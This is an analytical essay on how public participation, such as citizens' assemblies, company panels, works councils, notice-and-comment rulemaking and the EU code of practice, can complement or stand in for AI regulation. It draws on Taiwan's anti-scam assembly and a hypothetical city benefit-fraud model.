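Many people who use AI have no adequate law governing it. Their government may have passed nothing, or its rules may not apply to a developer on another continent. The case for relying on participation is strongest for these people, because although a company's panel looks weak compared with a law, their realistic alternative may be no say at all.

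### Two proposals for sharing power

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) favours participation over leaving AI to the market or the state. It treats AI as infrastructure, like utilities or schools, and draws on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's 1968 argument that residents have a right to shape their city instead of leaving it to specialists and investors. People would likewise have a right to help decide an AI system's goals, how it uses data and what risks are acceptable. A right to contest a decision, by contrast, mostly helps an individual correct a single result.

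Mushkani and colleagues adapt Arnstein's ladder into four tiers. In the lowest, consumers fill in feedback forms. In the second, private organisations decide how to use public input. The third is government control, and the highest is citizen control. They argue that markets neglect communities with little to spend. Governments can enforce standards, but officials may miss local knowledge or pursue other aims.

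To move up the tiers, they propose local AI councils that start as advisers and may later gain the power to make decisions. Data trusts would manage training data for the communities it came from and share out the benefits. Laypeople would be able to follow audits, and mediation panels would handle disputes. In fields such as aviation and healthcare, communities would set the aims and specialists would set the technical limits. They leave the question of who would pay for these measures to future research.

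The top tier still needs a state, because data trusts of this kind depend on ownership rights that courts will enforce. The nine projects Mushkani and colleagues review are also modest. In the most impressive, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to distribute donations. When tested on past data, it gave poor areas higher priority than human staff had. That is a good result for a charity, but it doesn't show how to control an industry of competing firms. Mushkani and colleagues themselves say participation can't solve every problem of oversight and should complement regulation.

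*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, is closer to existing government. Under co-governance, members of the public hold part of the power to decide, have some control over the agenda and stay involved for months or years. They share power with elected officials. The chapter suggests several mechanisms for AI:

- citizens' assemblies
- liaisons who live in a community and speak for it to the government
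- "scrutinizing assemblies", which study the options in a referendum and inform other voters
- something like notice-and-comment, where an agency publishes a draft rule and invites responses

The chapter's examples from AI do not meet its own definition. One is a 2024 US government request for comments, which drew 332 responses but gave respondents no power to decide anything. The CFPB's lending rule shows that an agency can receive far more comments and still change nothing. Porto Alegre is a better example, but its city council still had to approve the budget. Both proposals would therefore change how governments work rather than replace them.

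### Are legislatures too slow, or too close to industry?

A company can convene a panel within weeks and act on its advice in the next release, while a legislature can spend years on a law, which gives companies time to lobby against it. Lawmakers may also depend too much on companies for information, according to the co-governance chapter. It describes a friendly Senate hearing in 2023 at which Sam Altman of OpenAI called for regulation, and some observers feared that companies would end up writing the rules. The chapter proposes giving people outside the industry more access to officials, so that officials rely less on what companies tell them.

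The worry about capture applies even more to a company's own panel. To capture a legislature, a company has to win over members who answer to voters and also hear from its rivals, but it already controls its panel. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, raised this concern in a speech summarised in the group's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She asked whether a process can ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissioned it, or whether it is a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy.

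An assembly independent of the companies avoids this problem, but it is slower. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours meetings in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly, but concedes that there may not be enough time. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and having an assembly review afterwards whether they acted legitimately. This partial solution seems sensible, but it assumes that officials already have the legal power to act.

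Lawmakers' slowness is a good reason to use community participation in the meantime. If users find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the company should fix it this month rather than wait for a law. But once lawmakers are ready to act, their earlier slowness is no reason to prefer a community panel to legislation.

### What about people who have no vote?

People in Kenya and Indonesia don't vote for the US Congress or the European Parliament, whose laws bind many of the main AI developers. China's leaders, who control most of the other developers, don't face competitive elections even at home. But companies can consult people across borders, as OpenAI and Meta have both done in several countries.

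Governments outside the US, China and the EU have some power over AI companies. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training its AI on Brazilians' posts, and threatened a daily fine. The authority lifted the ban the next month, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object. But Brazil has more than 200 million people, and a company might withdraw its product from a smaller country rather than comply. Brazil also could not stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model in the US.

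In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose filling this gap with a global citizens' assembly, independent of both governments and AI companies. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang think the AI race will continue anyway, because each company and government fears that others will not slow down.

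They compare the situation to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if they stop trusting the others to cooperate. The solution is therefore to assure all sides that the others are slowing down, rather than to force them to, and this requires verification by someone they all trust. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government.

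This argument depends on how much a lab values racing alone compared with a shared slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab values a shared slowdown at 4, racing alone at 3, a race that everyone joins at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that its rival slows down, the lab does better by slowing down when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above two-thirds. A trusted witness could raise the lab's confidence that far. But if racing alone is worth 5, the lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, and it would take penalties, not a witness, to change that. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because it might ruin everyone, including the leader, but an executive who doubts that danger will value the lead more highly.

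Tang's own experience is with assemblies that a government convened. After a 2024 assembly on scam advertising, Tang says, Taiwan's digital ministry began to gather people harmed by each category of AI system to set the conditions for allowing such systems into the country. Unlike these groups, a global assembly would have no ministry that could act on its advice.

In *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, an October interview with Tang for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) gives another reason for interest in assemblies. Demand for AI regulation has surged, but people disagree about what kind they want and who should impose it, and polls show only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals.

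Campaigners for a "citizens' track" want to connect public deliberation to existing institutions. Davies and colleagues (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argue that international meetings on AI have excluded much of the world. They want local community assemblies and a global one to feed into those meetings through "docking points", places in the official process where leaders commit to hearing and considering the results. According to its website, Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign has the backing of about thirty organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Ugandan Women in AI.

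The campaign published its white paper on 6 July 2026, as the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is a far wider membership than any company panel's. But Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN designed the Dialogue as a space "to deliberate". A docking point there would give people in Uganda a hearing before a body that can't bind a developer either. Davies and colleagues also say that participation can overcome geopolitical gridlock and make governance harder to capture. Porto Alegre provides some support for the claim about capture, but the claim about gridlock is much harder to believe while the US and Chinese governments each fear falling behind.

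Even so, the best argument for relying on participation for a long time is that many people have no vote on a model's release. No world parliament is likely to give them one, so an advisory assembly may remain the only place where they can speak about it. The assembly would not displace a democratic decision, because nobody is making one on their behalf.

### Are statutes too coarse for everyday behaviour?

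Defenders of public-input programmes are right that a statute can't specify how a chatbot should answer every question about grief or religion. But legislatures usually leave such detail to an agency, as Congress did with fair lending.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a randomly selected People's AI Constitution Council choose a small set of constitutions for AI models. A company could get federal contracts only if its model followed one of them. This method wouldn't rely on a detailed statute or a company's goodwill. It would give the public influence over systems bought with public money while leaving companies some choice.

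The council's choices would have little effect on a company that doesn't want federal contracts. A president or Congress that disliked the council's constitutions could also drop the rule. Still, it seems safer to have a council drawn by lot write such standards than a president, who might use government contracts to make chatbots friendlier to the party in power.

Public input deserves a permanent role in setting a chatbot's tone and other defaults that users can change, since few people would want a regulator to choose them. That reasoning doesn't apply to behaviour that harms others. A lender's panel of borrowers can help word its rejection letters for as long as the lender wants, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what counts as discrimination.

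### What do affected people know that officials don't?

The co-governance chapter argues that residents have knowledge that outsiders could get only at great expense. It cites research on water and sanitation projects in Brazilian cities and irrigation in Taiwan, which found that services worked better when users took part. In south-eastern Kentucky, a federal rural programme employed a local liaison who had lived through a devastating flood. She led an effort to win grants for rebuilding homes and worked to raise the usual limit on aid.

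AI projects have similarly benefited from participation. Mushkani and colleagues describe a project in which speakers of African languages helped produce translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 languages. Outside engineers could not easily have done this without them.

People who use an irrigation channel can see whether water arrives, but an AI model is harder to observe. In Olken's experiment in Indonesia, villagers could catch theft from wages but not theft of materials. A family in Allegheny County can explain why poverty isn't neglect, but can't tell how much a risk score depends on poverty unless someone with access to the model checks. Local knowledge is also easy to exploit. Mushkani and colleagues report that outsiders repackaged some of the African translation work as products, and communities need enforceable rights over their data to prevent this.

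Local knowledge is useful no matter how good the government is, so this argument also supports permanent participation. But knowing how a system harms people doesn't entitle anyone to decide for everyone else what to do about it, and a regulator can use the same knowledge.

### How democratic is government oversight?

Critics of participation often compare a real panel with an ideal government. The US government's arrangement for testing new models in 2026 allows a more realistic comparison.

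In June, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give national security agencies early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

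Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was also deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases.

In August, officials discussed a fuller framework with AI executives. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that makers of the closed US models most capable at hacking "would have to voluntarily submit" them for testing. American models that anyone can download were exempt. Executives said skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light later.

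In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published the framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

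The American framework falls well short of democratic governance because Congress did not vote on it, and neither voters nor judges can properly assess rules they haven't seen. Americans did elect the president, though, whereas they don't elect the managers of AI companies. A company panel that publishes its questions and recommendations is still more open than the framework. Tang (2026) told the Japanese television programme *Hōdō 1930* that every check on AI must be open, transparent and verifiable, and the framework does not meet that standard.

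However, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, which no panel could have done. The obvious remedy is to put that power under a published law. Even some people in the industry would apparently prefer this. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a yearning for the kind of regulation that President Biden's administration favoured.

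Other governments have passed such laws. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect in 2027. That same month, however, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Smaller governments can act too, and Chwalisz mentions more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance around the world. So where a national government fails to regulate, another elected body may be able to step in before anyone has to rely on a company.

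The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, to take effect in stages. Bans on a few uses applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models followed that August. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The delay supports the complaint that legislation is slow and that industry can slow it further. But the Commission had to propose it openly and needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, whereas a company can postpone its own panel's recommendations without asking anyone.

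### How to keep a stopgap temporary

When legislatures are slow or captured, communities have reason to rely on participation, but only until the legislatures act. That could be a very long time for people who cannot vote for the governments with power over the main developers. Communities also have local knowledge that broad statutes miss, which justifies permanent participation alongside the law. None of these arguments justifies replacing a law that a democratic government can pass and enforce.

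A temporary process can easily become permanent, since the company has paid for it and has good reason to prefer it to a regulator. An expiry date alone is a poor safeguard, because if no law has passed by then, people lose the panel and get nothing in return, much as Facebook's users did when it ended their votes. It would be better to name at the start the law or public body that should take over, and to keep the process running until it does. An independent organisation should convene the process and hold its records, so that the company can't quietly close it or change its purpose. The company should also promise in writing not to cite the process as a reason to reject or delay a bill. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but the convenor could expose a breach.

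The lender with the thirty borrowers could do this now. A community organisation could convene a new panel that includes rejected applicants, and the lender could agree to give the panel monthly figures on how many people the employment-gap penalty excludes. The panel would hand over this task if a court or Congress restored the effects test, which the CFPB removed in April. Until then, the panel would send its findings to the CFPB and state lawmakers, who could ban the penalty at every lender in their state.

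## When does participation strengthen regulation?

Participation complements regulation when it feeds into, triggers or checks a public decision that keeps its own legal force. A panel of borrowers that sends its findings to lawmakers is one example. Some campaigners for participation want this kind of arrangement. In *The Participatory Turn*, Davies and Tennison (2025) argue that AI must not reshape workplaces and public services without "democratic oversight and control".

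The failures in earlier cases suggest seven conditions for a useful complement:

1. The law requires officials to consult people before deciding. Otherwise officials can skip the consultation, or hold it after they have signed a contract. The duty also has to be specific. US federal law tells states to seek "stakeholder input" on the apps that track home-care workers, but doesn't define the term, and Data & Society reports that states left out labour and disability advocates.
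2. Officials must answer the main objections in writing. This stops an objection from disappearing, as the one about poverty did in Allegheny County's records.
3. Someone independent of the developer runs the process. A developer that picks the members and the questions can avoid whatever threatens its business.
4. Participants can recommend not building the system. If they can't, the process produces only advice about features.
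5. Participants get paid and have their own expert. Unpaid meetings favour people with free evenings, and a panel without an expert has to rely on the developer's account of the model.
6. People can appeal to a court or regulator if officials break these rules. Without an appeal, officials can ignore the other duties at little cost.
7. A public body makes the final decision and answers for it. Voters then know whom to blame, which they could not know when the TVA bargained privately with the agricultural colleges.

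American environmental law provides the longest experience with several of these conditions. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the effects of major projects and take public comments before approving them. Data & Society cites a 2008 National Academies review, which found that participation was, on average, associated with better and more legitimate decisions. Agencies have also abandoned some projects that the public was likely to oppose. Other studies found that giving residents technical advisers led to better decisions and more public confidence. These findings are averages across very different processes, and Data & Society warns that badly designed processes can backfire.

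### Taiwan's online assembly

Taiwan's assembly in March 2024 is probably the best-known public deliberation on AI to have preceded a law. Criminals were using the names of famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to advertise scams on social media. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, commissioned a university to hold an online assembly on AI and "information integrity", or how far people can rely on what they see online.

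The organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. On 23 March, 447 people met for an afternoon in 44 online groups and put questions to experts. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 of them stayed to the end and completed surveys before and after the event. The organisers chose people to match the population by age, sex and region, but 88 per cent of the participants had a degree.

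The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports how participants rated 17 proposals. After the discussion, about 90 per cent wanted platforms to make users label AI-generated content, and 85.5 per cent wanted large fines for platforms whose use of AI damages information integrity. Support fell for 14 of the proposals, usually by a few points, but support for a duty to disclose algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent. In separate questions, around 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear the main responsibility, and around 85 per cent agreed that the government should, which gave lawmakers little help in choosing between them.

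On 17 April Tang presented the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records Tang telling them that the ministry had become the regulator of large advertising platforms that week. Meta's representative replied that the company's own Community Forums had reached similar conclusions, but no regulator backed those forums.

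The cabinet approved a draft anti-fraud law in May, and the legislature passed it in July without much debate, as the law professor Lo (2024) described. The Act's main duties for large platforms appear in Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*:

- They must verify who places and pays for each advertisement, and disclose it.
- They must label advertisements that show a person's likeness generated with AI.
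- They must remove or block a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it. A platform that fails in its duties over scam advertisements may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.
- Breaches can cost between NT$200,000 and NT$10 million (about US$7,000 to US$345,000), with heavier sanctions for serious cases.

Tang has since said that the assembly's ideas "became law". The ministry's report more modestly describes the draft law as in line with public expectations. Scam advertisements had been a public grievance for years, and in September 2023 the government had already approved rules on how police should apply penalties under a securities law that restricts what platforms may advertise (Taipei Times, 2023). The 17 proposals included labels and fines, but not identity checks on advertisers or compensation for victims, although Tang did tell the companies that participants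 wanted verification, for example through digital signatures. The assembly probably helped a popular law pass and influenced parts of it, but the government might well have passed something similar without it.

Taiwan met some of the seven conditions. A public body convened the assembly, kept the final decision and could enforce the result. However, no law required the ministry to consult anyone, and the ministry set the agenda. Companies also had more access than citizens. When the Ministry of Digital Affairs later fined Meta, it said it had spoken to the platforms many times while drafting the Act and its detailed rules. The public had an afternoon in March and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, 30 days to comment on the proposed rules.

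The results of the law are disputed. By June 2025 the ministry counted fewer than 1,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week, down from more than 30,000 in May 2024, and it credited its AI scanning (Taipei Times (2025)). Tang called the problem "all but solved". In September 2026, opposition legislators said that fraud had cost people NT$164.3 billion in two years and that 90 per cent of scam advertisements came from Meta's platforms, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億*. They complained that the average fine was only NT$31,000 per case. SETN also reported that the ministry had fined Meta NT$10 million on a single day in August 2026, half of it over the disclosure of AI-generated likenesses. The losses may include many frauds that didn't begin with an advertisement, so the ministry and the legislators could both be partly right.

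### Workers' rights over technology

Scandinavian unions influenced workplace software decades before the first citizens' assembly on AI. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to 1970s projects in which researchers helped unions respond to automation. In Norway, the Iron and Metal Workers' Union had its members study the systems their employers were planning. A 1975 national agreement between unions and employers then required management to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems before putting its decisions into effect, in language that non-specialists could understand. Employees could also elect a representative to deal with these systems.

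Elmqvist and colleagues write that having influence over new technology made workers less resistant to it, but that this happened in countries with strong unions and worker protections. Norwegian workers could bargain collectively if management ignored them, whereas the users of a chatbot can do little more than stop using it. Scale also limits the method. Elmqvist and colleagues concentrate on systems that people adapt from large general-purpose models, because no community-based process could overcome the cost of taking part in training the general-purpose models themselves.

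Germany has gone further by putting such rights into a statute. Employees in most private workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. Either side can challenge its ruling in a labour court.

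Under a 2021 reform, employers must inform the council in good time when they plan to use AI. The law presumes that the council needs an outside expert to assess it, and the employer pays for the expert. This addresses a problem that Amsterdam's Participation Council and most user panels have faced: the people proposing a system usually know far more about it than the people assessing it.

The right is limited. In January 2024 a works council in Hamburg asked the labour court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer could not see what employees typed and so could not use the tool to monitor them. Well under half of private-sector employees have a works council. A council also represents only employees, so at the lender it could negotiate over software that tracks the loan officers, but not over the model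 that scores applicants.

### Comments that a court can enforce

Federal rulemaking in the United States is a test of the duty to answer. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone and explain their final decision. Courts also require agencies to respond to significant comments, and can strike down a rule that the agency hasn't justified.

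The public's right to have its comments answered has changed government decisions. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the agency had failed to explain why it did not simply require airbags. The government issued a new rule the following year. In 2024 the Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that crosses state lines, because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered one objection in the comments. Several states and industrial companies brought that case, so this right can also help opponents of regulation.

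Companies are better placed than the public to use the comment process. Jason and Susan Yackee studied comments on 40 federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) and found that agencies were more likely to move a rule in the direction businesses wanted when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the reason. Agencies usually ask for comments after drafting the rule, when they have already made the main choices. Members of the public send short comments that describe the issue in many different ways, while companies address the points the agency has singled out. Some comments that seem to come from ordinary people repeat industry messages.

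Cohen and colleagues would involve the public while an agency is still choosing its priorities, and pay people for sustained work. They would also have agencies restrict or counterbalance industry's input. Counterbalancing seems safer, since an agency needs technical facts from companies, and a company it refused to hear would have a good argument in court. An expert working for the public could do more to offset industry's influence than a rule that keeps company engineers away.

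### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI involved far more people than Taiwan's assembly, but they did not take part on equal terms. The code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act on transparency, copyright and the safety of the most capable models. Signing it is voluntary, but developers must meet those duties whether or not they sign.

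The European Commission's AI Office began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up. The chairs published three drafts for comment before the final text of July 2025. This gave outsiders several chances to object before the text was settled, which American agencies seldom offer.

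Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly took part in large online meetings and sent written comments. Reporters Without Borders had already walked out in March because it thought the drafts did too little to protect access to reliable news.

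Part of the imbalance comes from the AI Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers "to participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process". The Commission had some reason to meet developers separately, since they know their own models and would have to follow the code. But it could have met the other participants separately too, and published a record of every meeting.

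It is hard to tell how much this access changed the code. The final text requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with making weapons such as biological ones. Discrimination is not on the list, although developers must consider whether their models create other serious risks, including to fundamental rights. Civil society groups had wanted stronger language, but Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went too far, so developers evidently didn't get everything they wanted either.

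The process did leave responsibility with a public body. The Commission and the member states had to judge whether the code was adequate, and from August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Appeal is the weak point, because EU courts rarely hear challenges from people whom a measure does not directly and individually affect. A group that felt shut out of the drafting therefore had little chance of suing over it.

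### Could a ledger make promises stick?

Even a fair process can lose its effect when a developer updates the model. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a "Participation Ledger" to prevent this. It is a digital record that links what people contributed to what the developers changed. Suppose residents in a planning workshop notice that an image generator leaves wheelchair-accessible paths out of its street designs:

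1. The ledger stores their comment, with the terms on which they agreed to its use and any payment.
2. The developers record their fix and link it to the comment.
3. They also write a test, such as a set of prompts and a scoring guide, and run it again on every new version.
4. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher", a formal request to pause that feature until the developers repair it.
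5. The residents can earn credits when their test catches a fault, and the organisation can convert these into pay.

Mushkani compared the public documents of four urban AI projects with this standard. Only one project stated how it paid participants, and one of the others had collected more than 42,000 annotations. None fully explained which contributions led to which changes.

The tests are the best part of the proposal because they turn a complaint from a single workshop into a check that the developers have to keep passing. The vouchers have limited force because they work only inside an organisation that has agreed to obey them, for instance through a purchasing contract. Mushkani acknowledges that the ledger is "not a legal instrument", and no organisation has yet used it in a live public service. Mushkani has checked that a computer can store and validate sample entries, but has not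 tested whether anyone would honour a voucher.

The ledger is also better suited to improving a system than to rejecting one. It links each contribution to a change and a test, but if residents say that the city shouldn't use the system at all, there may be no change to record. Pandey and Saxena's warning about agencies that hear only what fits their forms applies here. Mushkani also recognises that organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields instead of sharing power. So a public agency could usefully require a ledger in its contracts, but it should use another process to decide whether to buy the system.

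### A city wants to flag benefit fraud

To see what the conditions change, suppose a city receives 10,000 benefit applications a year, 300 of them fraudulent. A company offers a model that would flag 60 per cent of the fraudulent applications and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 180 fraudulent applications and 970 honest ones, so about 84 per cent of the people referred to investigators would have done nothing wrong. A panel of 24 claimants considers the model and votes 17 to 7 against it.

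In the first version, the panel replaces a public decision. The welfare department and the company convene it together, and the department tells the city council that no vote or ordinance is needed because claimants will decide. After the panel votes no, the department can call the vote advisory, adjust the model and ask a new panel, without having to tell the council. If the department accepts the refusal, 24 people have decided for every taxpayer and claimant in the city, and residents who want more checks on fraud can't vote them out.

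In the second version, an ordinance requires the city to consult claimants before it invites bids. The city's ombudsman draws the panel's members by lot, pays them and hires a statistician, who calculates the 84 per cent figure. The panel votes no by the same margin and publishes its reasons, along with those of the seven who disagreed. The department must reply in writing within 60 days, and the council then votes in public.

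| After the panel says no | Panel replaces the decision | Panel feeds into the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can the city still use the model? | Yes, if the department chooses | Only if the council votes for it |
| Who must explain the choice? | Nobody | The department and the council |
| Can claimants challenge a broken promise to consult? | Probably not | Yes, in court under the ordinance |
| Can voters reverse the result? | Only if the council takes the issue back | Yes, by electing a different council |

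Claimants in either version could still use general laws on discrimination and data protection. In the second version, the council could still overrule them, but it would have to do so in public, knowing that most of the people flagged would be innocent. Amsterdam's councillors first heard about Smart Check a year after benefit recipients had told officials to stop it.

The ordinance could make the refusal harder to override by requiring a two-thirds vote. That would protect claimants, who are a minority and often unpopular, but it would also let a small unelected group block what most councillors want. A three-month delay followed by a second vote seems a better compromise. It gives opponents time to organise and leaves the decision with councillors, whom voters can remove.

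If the council approved the model on conditions, a ledger could help enforce them. The contract might allow no more than half of the flags to be wrong, require the company to test every new version against that limit, and let the ombudsman suspend the model if it fails. The company's current model would fail that test, so the city could not switch it on.

If the council rejected the model, it would still receive 300 fraudulent applications a year. The panel could help here too, since claimants know which questions on the form confuse people and which documents are hard to get. Clearer forms would reduce honest mistakes and leave investigators more time for fraud.
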